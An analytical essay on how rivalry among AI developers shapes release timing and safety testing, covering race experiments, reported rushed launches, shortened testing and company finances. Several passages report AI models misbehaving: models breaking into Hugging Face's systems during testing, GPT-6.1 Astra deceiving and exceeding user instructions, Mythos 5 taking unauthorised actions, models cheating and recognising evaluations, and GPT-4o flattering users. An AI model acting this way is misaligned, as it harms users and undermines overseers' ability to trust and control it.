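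Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round than choosing Safe, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race, a player could expect to earn:

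| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win if the rival doesn't respond, and it adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. Players were therefore always strongly tempted to move slightly ahead.

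This may help explain why, in the main planned comparison, people chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, which the experimenters had measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's next choice. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

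The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. But that result barely reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates suggest that being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe.

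In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Google Gemini models. People also differed from one another more than most of the models varied from one race to the next, so although GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, its choices did not follow the same patterns.

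Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Adding rivals did not consistently make the models more or less careful. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was in last place and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. The pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive who liked risk. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

A language model may not understand the race it is playing. Pham and colleagues separately tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The test did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may well do better.

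Both experiments are weak evidence about AI companies because the players had no customers, employees or safety teams, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The human results still suggest that people may respond more to a competitor's behaviour than to the stated level of danger, which would matter if executives do the same.

### How AI releases differ from these games

In the safety race and the experiment, the winner gets nearly everything. Companies in second place have done better in the AI market, as the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show. In the first example, this makes *F* closer to $82 million than to zero and lengthens testing. When a product creates a new market, the competition is more like a race for one prize.

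Most of the game-theory models end after one release, whereas frontier AI developers release a new model every month or two. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up when a company that is behind can't leap ahead. AI developers often overtake one another, so a small lead is unlikely to drive anyone out, and a company that comes second soon has another chance. But the pressure to hurry returns with each release, and a company that cuts its testing short every time could do more harm than one that does so once.

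More competitors increase the pressure to release early when nobody knows who is ready. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of releasing in a given week. With one rival, the developer in the earlier example does best to release in week 9. With two, the chance that at least one releases in a given week is 19%, and the best date moves to week 8. With five, the chance is 41% and the best date is week 7. An agreement between two companies also does little good if a third can take their customers.

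Finally, these games assume that developers know what each outcome is worth, but real developers have to guess. Suppose second place is worth $82 million, but both companies believe it is worth only $50 million. The first release then comes in week 5 instead of week 7, and the company that releases first earns $50 million while its rival earns $82 million. Good evidence about how many customers will wait for a later model could therefore add two weeks of testing, even if nothing else about the market changed.

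## What rival launches have done to release dates and testing

The theory of pre-emption predicts that a company will release early and test less when it fears a rival. This is difficult to check against real launches because developers seldom publish their planned release dates and usually deny changing them in response to a competitor.

### What would show that a rival moved a date

The best evidence that a rival's launch changed a release date would be an internal document giving the original date, the new date and the reason for the change. Staff can also explain the reason, but those who talk to reporters may be unusually unhappy, and each may know only part of the story. A leaked date followed by an earlier launch shows that the schedule changed, but not why.

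Evidence of how rival launches affect release dates and testing is often incomplete. The September 2026 report about Anthropic's plans gave a motive for releasing a model but no original release date. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes competitive pressure in general but doesn't mention any particular launch.

Launches that come close together are even weaker evidence that one company was responding to another. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If those four launches were spread out, roughly half the days in that period fell within three days of one of them, so a rival that chose its launch date at random had about an even chance of appearing to respond to Google.

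Google may have sped up because of competition, but it could also have had more compute or divided one family of models into more releases. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, went only to selected users at first, so the count also depends on what qualifies as a release. Showing that a rival affected the timing would require knowing the launch date Google had planned for each model before the rival acted.

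### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. OpenAI was trying to keep its lead in what *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) calls "an increasingly crowded market". The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference and take attention away from Google.

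OpenAI seems to have set GPT-4o's launch date before it knew the test results. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that the company sent the invitations before its safety team had started its tests. According to a Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal also ran, testers then squeezed their evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Many staff expected the model to pass but were upset that the company was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

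An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. According to The Decoder, a member of the testing team said it had completed every test on a compressed timeline, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Both sides agree that the team did the tests quickly to meet a launch date, but they disagree about whether the hurry made the tests worse.

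It is less clear how far Google's conference moved the launch date. Nobody has published the date OpenAI would have chosen otherwise, so the conference might have brought the launch forward by a month or a few days.

OpenAI held back GPT-4o's new voice feature until the autumn to run more safety tests. To launch before a rival, a company can release the parts that are ready and keep testing the rest, but this does little good if the part it rushed is the dangerous one.

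### OpenAI's "code red"

There is better evidence that the release date changed for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and quickly added it to its search engine and other products. On 1 December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that he delayed other projects, including advertising, to free people and computing power for this work. Competition can therefore delay some products as well as speed up others.

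The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the launch forward, provisionally to 9 December, because of pressure from competitors. A copy of the report on techyes adds that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, a shortage of servers or rivals' announcements. OpenAI released the model on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reports that some employees had wanted to postpone the release to improve the model further.

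Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the release date. She said it had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had been building the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Those customers must have received a version before Altman wrote his memo.

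Simo's account rules out OpenAI having built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. It is harder to reconcile with The Verge's claim about the date, but if OpenAI had planned to launch between 12 and 31 December, the code red brought the release forward by at most 20 days. None of these reports says which work OpenAI dropped to save the time, or whether any of it was safety testing.

OpenAI had changed its priorities over a loss of customers that turned out to be smaller than Altman had feared. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that he expected to end the code red in January.

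### Shorter tests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had already been spending less time on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but that some had only days with the new o3 model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI reportedly wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

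The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat. Six months was the whole period available for testing GPT-4, while "days" was the time some individual testers had with o3. METR, one of the outside organisations that tested o3, had three weeks, which is still less than an eighth of six months. According to Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*, METR wrote that more thorough work would probably reveal further abilities or risks.

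Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. This clause is unusually direct evidence that a competitor's release could change what OpenAI requires of its own models, although it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever used it. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

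Google showed similar signs of haste. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* quotes a February 2025 memo in which Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks). He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and said staff should trust users more. The following month Google released Gemini 2.5 without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and safety tests. It published an incomplete card three weeks later and added results from its tests for dangerous abilities on 28 April, 34 days after the launch. Google may have done those tests before the release, but outsiders could not check the results until afterwards.

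By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said they were getting far less time before each release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't name the developers or give the number of testers affected. Testers have a reason to stay quiet, since developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

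### Less time and less testing

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2025, told CNBC that tests took less time because the company had made them more efficient. A spokesperson added that OpenAI was devoting more staff and computing power to them. Shorter testing can be just as thorough, since 20 people can do as much in two weeks as four people can in ten. But OpenAI would have needed to test about 26 times as fast to fit six months of work into one week. The Financial Times' sources contradicted the company, saying that testing had fewer resources. OpenAI didn't publish its testing hours or budget, which might have shown which account was right.

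Limited access to a model can constrain outside testing as much as a short schedule. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a usage limit. Suppose five groups each need to run a test that requires 60,000 requests, and they equally share a connection that allows 1,000 requests an hour. Each group can make 4,800 requests a day, so the test takes twelve and a half days. If the developer gives each group its own connection with the same limit, the test takes two and a half days, with no loss of quality.

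Other work is much harder to speed up. Testers may need to find a fault, wait for engineers to fix it and then test the fixed model. If each round takes five days and the model needs three rounds, the work takes 15 days no matter how many testers the developer hires.

Safety tests also have to be run on the version of a model that customers will use. METR tested an earlier version of o3, which one former OpenAI employee called "bad practice". OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Heidecke similarly told CNBC that OpenAI had tested near-final versions of o1 for dangerous abilities, and that later changes were too small to require new tests. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that some of the company's staff thought o1 was released too soon. The later changes to o1 may well have been too small to affect its raw ability, but a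 small change can still alter a model's behaviour a good deal.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users excessively. Some expert testers had noticed before the launch that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well, then withdrew it within days. More testing time might not have prevented the mistake, since the testers had already found the problem and the company gave their judgement too little weight.

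Testing has also become harder and more expensive. Chan told Axios that models cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a developer wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. A tester given as many weeks in 2026 as in 2024 would probably learn less about the model.

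### Evidence from structural biology

AI companies don't publish enough information for anyone to measure how competition affects the quality of their tests. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured a similar effect among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists who publish a shape first get most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks another team publishing first.

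The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. For many projects, it records when a team collected its experimental data and when it submitted the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could see how long the team worked on it. The archive also contains objective measures of quality, such as how much fine detail a structure shows and how well it fits data the team set aside as a check.

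Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew beforehand about each molecule to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They used this prediction to measure how important a project looked before anyone finished it. Projects that looked more important attracted more competing teams, took less time, and produced lower-quality structures.

Important molecules might simply be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists in large programmes whose job was to produce many structures, and who had less to gain from publishing first. The links between importance, speed and quality were weaker in these programmes than among ordinary teams. Difficulty could explain the links that remained in the programmes, but competition is the most likely reason they were stronger among ordinary teams.

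Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

AI developers lose less by coming second than the biologists do, which should make them hurry less. They can also fix a model after release if they run it on their own machines.

Another difference, which makes the comparison more worrying, is that customers can easily tell whether a model writes good software but have much more trouble judging whether it would help someone build a weapon. A developer that rushes out a model that codes poorly may lose sales, so competition could improve the qualities customers can see while damaging those they can't. The biology study supports the view that racing lowers quality, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect in AI.

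### The case for releasing early and often

Developers reply that some faults appear only when the public uses a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him and criticises companies for testing "in the wild". OpenAI has long argued that a series of small releases gives society time to adapt, while a company that worked in secret for years might release something nobody was ready for.

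The first argument is correct about rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful in one in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 5,000 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times on the first day.

But a limited release would reveal the same fault with far less harm. If selected customers held one million conversations, they would see the fault about ten times on average, and almost certainly at least once. The argument therefore supports giving some real users early access much more than it supports rushing a general release.

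Public use also reveals some faults better than others. People posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery online within days, and OpenAI could reverse the update because it controlled the model. But a criminal who finds that a model will help with an attack has no reason to report it.

Anthropic's Mythos model provides some evidence on whether society needs a general release to adapt. Anthropic revealed the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting past computer defences, Fortune (2026) reports. A public version, Fable 5, came out nine weeks later. Axios credits the April announcement with pushing the US government into a new role as the industry's gatekeeper, so the government began to adapt before the public could use the model. Ordinary businesses and schools probably learn more from using a product than from reading about it, so early release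 still has some advantage for them.

Frequent releases can make each step smaller, but they help people adapt only if people have time to learn from one release before the next. Google released four models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. An outside tester that needed three weeks per model would still have been studying the first when the second came out.

Changing a model's release date does not prevent harm it causes while still inside the company. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued afterwards that release to outsiders "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He and some other testers want to examine models during training. This would also make their work less vulnerable to a hurried launch,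 because they could begin months before anyone set a release date.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

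The decision probably cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. The earlier rough estimate was that a strong new model might add $300 million a week to its sales. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on sale for five weeks before GPT-6.2 replaced it, OpenAI gave up about $1.5 billion, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. The true figure may be much lower, because many buyers would only have switched from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's October sales fell short of its expectations, possibly because its forecast had counted on the new model.

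OpenAI was in a good position to wait when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about a week before the cancellation. Businesses were moving to Astra from Anthropic's Fable. Altman had also just ruled out a stock market listing that year.

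The faults would have been bad for business too. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, and companies are unlikely to trust such a model if it deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident could have been extremely damaging. Shelving the model shows that a failed safety test can stop a launch at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its products were falling behind and customers would never notice the fault.

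### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Dario Amodei announced several delays in his 30 November essay, and some reports treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks applied to the start of training. Amodei did not say how long general releases would be paused.

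| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What the delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of finished models |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A later start on the model's successor |
| Full use of one frontier model by staff | Amodei did not say | Help with the company's own research |

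Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale. The newest, Fable 5.2, was three weeks old. Anthropic had recently been making a major release about every 33 days, which would have put the next one around 12 December. Amodei wrote that the company had already pushed back some launches and called the delays costly, but he gave no figures. If a finished model would add $300 million a week in sales, each month of waiting would cost about $1.3 billion.

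The pretraining delay could eventually cost a similar amount per week if it postpones the next model's release. Six weeks at $300 million would be $1.8 billion, about 1.4% of the cash Anthropic held in June. The cost may be lower because research continues during the delay and Anthropic can use the chips for other work.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had not published the November start date in advance, so outsiders have to rely on Amodei's account. Another reader thought that an employee would expose a false claim. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security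 work, which would be a lot to give up just to disguise a normal schedule.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of about $105 billion, far more than the delays were likely to cost. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which may have affected the price. Investors may also have cared more about Amodei's call for rules that would slow every company than about the delays.

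Anthropic had sold shares less than two weeks earlier, which made waiting much easier to afford. OpenAI, its main rival, had also lost time to safety problems. Altman said OpenAI had paused training after the July break-in, and it had since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks that summer, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

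Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve its filters. The government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and releasing a stronger model with weak filters could have led to another order. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes such sacrifices only some of the time, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. In November it had a new model on sale and plenty of cash, so it could wait at least a few weeks without much risk of losing customers.

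## Which pressures weigh most on which developers

Richer developers do not always wait longer to release models. Anthropic's delays of November 2026, which followed its share sale, suggest that money can help a developer wait because it can do without next month's sales. But Google released models in quick succession that autumn, even though its parent company, Alphabet, makes about $40 billion of operating profit a quarter. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was burning cash quickly.

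Where a developer's money comes from may explain more than how much it has, because the source determines whom the company must satisfy. Developers fall into roughly six groups:

- companies that must raise money soon, such as OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax
- newly listed companies with large cash reserves, of which Anthropic is the only clear case
- divisions of profitable companies, such as Google's and Meta's
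- parts of a larger industrial group, such as xAI inside SpaceX
- companies that rely on an owner or a state, such as DeepSeek and, in part, France's Mistral
- companies with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence

### Companies that need more outside money

OpenAI has to persuade investors before its cash runs out, so investors are likely to influence it more than anyone else does. If so, it will favour projects that raise sales before its next funding round or planned listing. Greg Brockman's memo on revenue fits that prediction. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, although a model that deceived customers might have alarmed investors too.

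Z.ai and MiniMax face this pressure every day, because their shares trade in Hong Kong and their losses far exceed their revenue. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million yuan, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). MiniMax lost $358 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), on revenue of about $117 million.

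Customers can also leave these companies more easily than before. Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own servers. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports that online access, which customers pay for by the token, grew from 15% to 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue in a year. One analyst told the newspaper that this kind of revenue depends almost entirely on how good the model is. A company that falls behind could therefore lose sales and investors at the same time.

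Investors seem to reward better models. MiniMax's shares rose 16% on 31 August, helped by news about its product H3 Max, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). The article also says that Z.ai was worth 4.6 times as much as MiniMax on only 1.2 times the revenue, and attributes the gap to Z.ai's stronger models. But Z.ai was also growing faster. Its run-rate revenue in August was $1.6 billion, about twice MiniMax's, so investors were paying roughly 2.3 times as much for each dollar of Z.ai's current sales as for each dollar of MiniMax's.

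In January 2027, many early shareholders in both companies will be free to sell for the first time. When some of MiniMax's shares became free to trade in July 2026, the price fell 18% in a day. The next few weeks are a test of whether share prices drive release dates. If they do, both companies should try to launch their best models shortly before the January dates.

### Anthropic after its listing

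Anthropic can pay its bills for the coming year, and outside shareholders can't outvote its co-founders. Its most urgent pressure is therefore probably the risk of losing customers, which would make it release faster when customers are leaving than when they are staying. It released Opus 5.5 in September, while business spending was moving to OpenAI's Astra. It then paused general releases in November, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out.

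Both decisions fit, but the share sale came between them, so Anthropic may have hurried before it had the money and stopped hurrying afterwards. A better test would be a period when it still had plenty of cash but was losing customers again. If it kept its safety pauses then, both customers and investors would have less influence than they appear to.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also has revenue from satellite internet and rocket launches. All three companies now spend more on capital investment, mainly data centres and chips, than they earn in operating profit. The table gives their third-quarter 2026 results, taken from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Meta (2026), *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut,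 2026).

| | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Capital spending per dollar of revenue | $0.40 | $0.54 | $1.34 |

Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion at Alphabet and negative $2.1 billion at Meta, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Even rich developers have therefore started using outside funding. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. In the third quarter it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

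Alphabet needs that money much less than OpenAI does. It could have closed the gap in the third quarter by cutting its capital spending by 18%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet has signed $1.08 trillion of commitments, more than Anthropic or OpenAI. But that is only about twice its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments are each about 13 times theirs.

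Investors can still hurt Alphabet, whose shares fell 12.64% the day after it published these results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). But the complaints in Gerut's article were about spending and weak growth in Search, and nobody quoted there said Google was releasing models too slowly.

Google is profitable, yet because of its search business it can have as much to lose from a delayed release as a company short of cash. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter, but its yearly growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% and then 12%. Some investors fear that people will ask a chatbot instead of searching. If a four-week delay to a model cost Google half of 1% of its search revenue for a year, it would lose about $1.3 billion, roughly what OpenAI might lose in sales by releasing a strong model four weeks late.

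A better chatbot from Google could also take people away from its search advertisements, but if they are going to switch to chatbots anyway, Google would rather they switched to Gemini.

Google has more protection among business customers. Its cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, so Google makes money when businesses choose Claude. Patience reports that Google's new agent for office work picks between Gemini and Claude for each job. Google should therefore feel the most pressure from competition for consumers, and should hurry most with the models it puts into Search. It added Gemini 3 to Search soon after launch, but released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. These two launches fit the prediction but are far too few to confirm it.

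Meta's case is harder to explain because advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue. Better models may help Meta choose which posts and advertisements to show people, but it can use them for that without releasing them. A general release must serve some other purpose, most likely to appeal to investors and recruits.

Meta had reason to impress both developers and investors. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers in 2025, and its operating profit had fallen 37% in a year. Its capital spending had nearly doubled, and legal settlements cost it billions more, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. In the statement accompanying the results, Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model".

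Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open in October, before it published those results on the 21st. If a company reports every 13 weeks, a model launched at a random time has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the three weeks before a report, so the timing is weak evidence. The explanation will be much more plausible if Meta keeps releasing strong models for years without building a sales force for them.

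### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX earns a lot from the success of a rival, Anthropic. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second, including revenue from leasing computing power to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the quarter, it provided $3.75 billion, or about half of the segment's revenue.

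SpaceX could justify taking those chips back only if its own Grok models would earn more than $1.25 billion a month from them, or enough later revenue to make up the difference. It therefore has less reason than OpenAI to rush out a model for immediate sales, but it does need customers for its data centres. The AI segment's capital spending was $16.44 billion in the quarter, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

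Investors are probably the stronger pressure here. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and had $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). That would cover about eight months of capital spending at the third-quarter rate if no other money came in. Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's debt will rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Lenders will want the data centres to earn money, and a long lease may satisfy them better than a new version of Grok.

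SpaceX's behaviour gives mixed evidence about its priorities. It leased chips to competitors, as one would expect if it mainly wanted to fill its data centres. But it also bought Cursor and priced Grok 4.5 well below Opus 4.8, which looks like a serious attempt to win programmers as customers.

### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company then raised about 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

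Most of the other investors have little influence over DeepSeek's release dates because they accepted terms that limit their power to vote or sell. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, these investors, apart from a national AI fund, had to invest through an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

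DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). The round took four months, during which the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million. Tencent's contribution of 10 billion yuan would have bought about 670 of these servers at the start of the round and 530 at the end. Rising prices gave DeepSeek a reason to raise money and buy chips quickly, but not to release a model quickly.

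Chinese state investors provided 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second. It's unclear whether this larger share pushes DeepSeek to release faster, because a government might want a public success or might prefer to keep a powerful model away from foreign rivals.

If DeepSeek faces little pressure from sales and investors, it would probably charge low prices, publish its weights and accept long gaps between models. Its low prices and open weights fit this pattern, although a company that needed profits could also charge less if its models were efficient. If DeepSeek began reserving models for paying customers, that would suggest its new investors had changed its priorities.

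Mistral depends more on its customers. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung and a European Commission fund led the round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). OpenAI burns roughly €3 billion a month, so Mistral can't match the largest developers' spending.

Mistral presents itself in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* as a supplier that customers can control, and it offers to train custom models for them. A government that wants a European supplier is unlikely to leave because OpenAI launched a product a week earlier. Mistral should therefore worry more about falling far behind than about being beaten to a particular release. This argument would be stronger if Mistral kept its government and industrial customers through a year without a leading model.

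### Companies without a product

Safe Superintelligence has no customers or sales, but it depends on investors' patience and on its staff, who could earn more elsewhere. Losing staff is probably the more immediate worry, since its co-founder and first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

A company like this would probably release nothing, or at most publish a result or give a demonstration when it needs more money. Its silence doesn't prove that it is resisting pressure, because outsiders can't tell whether it has a model worth releasing. Investors may also be willing to wait years for a return on the $2 billion it raised in 2025, but not if it had raised $100 billion.

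### Do richer developers wait longer?

Release rates suggest that developers with weaker finances don't necessarily release models more often. Google released a model about every 12 days during its busiest period in autumn 2026. Anthropic released one about every 33 days on average from May to November, and OpenAI made three main releases from September to November, or about one a month. Anthropic had much safer finances than OpenAI but released models at about the same rate.

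But frequent releases don't necessarily mean short tests. Suppose a company has four teams, and each spends 24 weeks on a model, including six weeks of testing. It can release a model every six weeks. With eight teams it can release one every three weeks and still test each model for six weeks. Google may release more often because it can afford to build more models at once.

The wait between finishing a model and releasing it would be a better measure, but companies seldom publish it. Comparing the same company at different times avoids some of the problem, since its size, owners and habits differ less:

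- Google was rich in 2021, when it kept its chatbot from the public, and rich in 2025, when Sergey Brin told staff that the final race had begun. In between, ChatGPT had given Google a serious competitor.
- Anthropic was small in 2022, when it held Claude back. By 2026 it was releasing a model about once a month.

Competition is a better explanation than wealth for why Google and Anthropic began to move faster. Google had not become poorer, and Anthropic had become far richer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic in 2022 had no product, few chips and much smaller bills.

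Money seems to make a delay easier once a company has another reason for it, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Big Technology links to a July report that Google delayed a Gemini launch because of the model's performance. Google had reason to hurry because its models were behind the best American ones that summer, but releasing a poor model would not have helped it catch up, and it could afford to wait for a better one.

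OpenAI's decision to wait on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can delay a release without being rich. Already having a good product on sale may help as much as having cash reserves.

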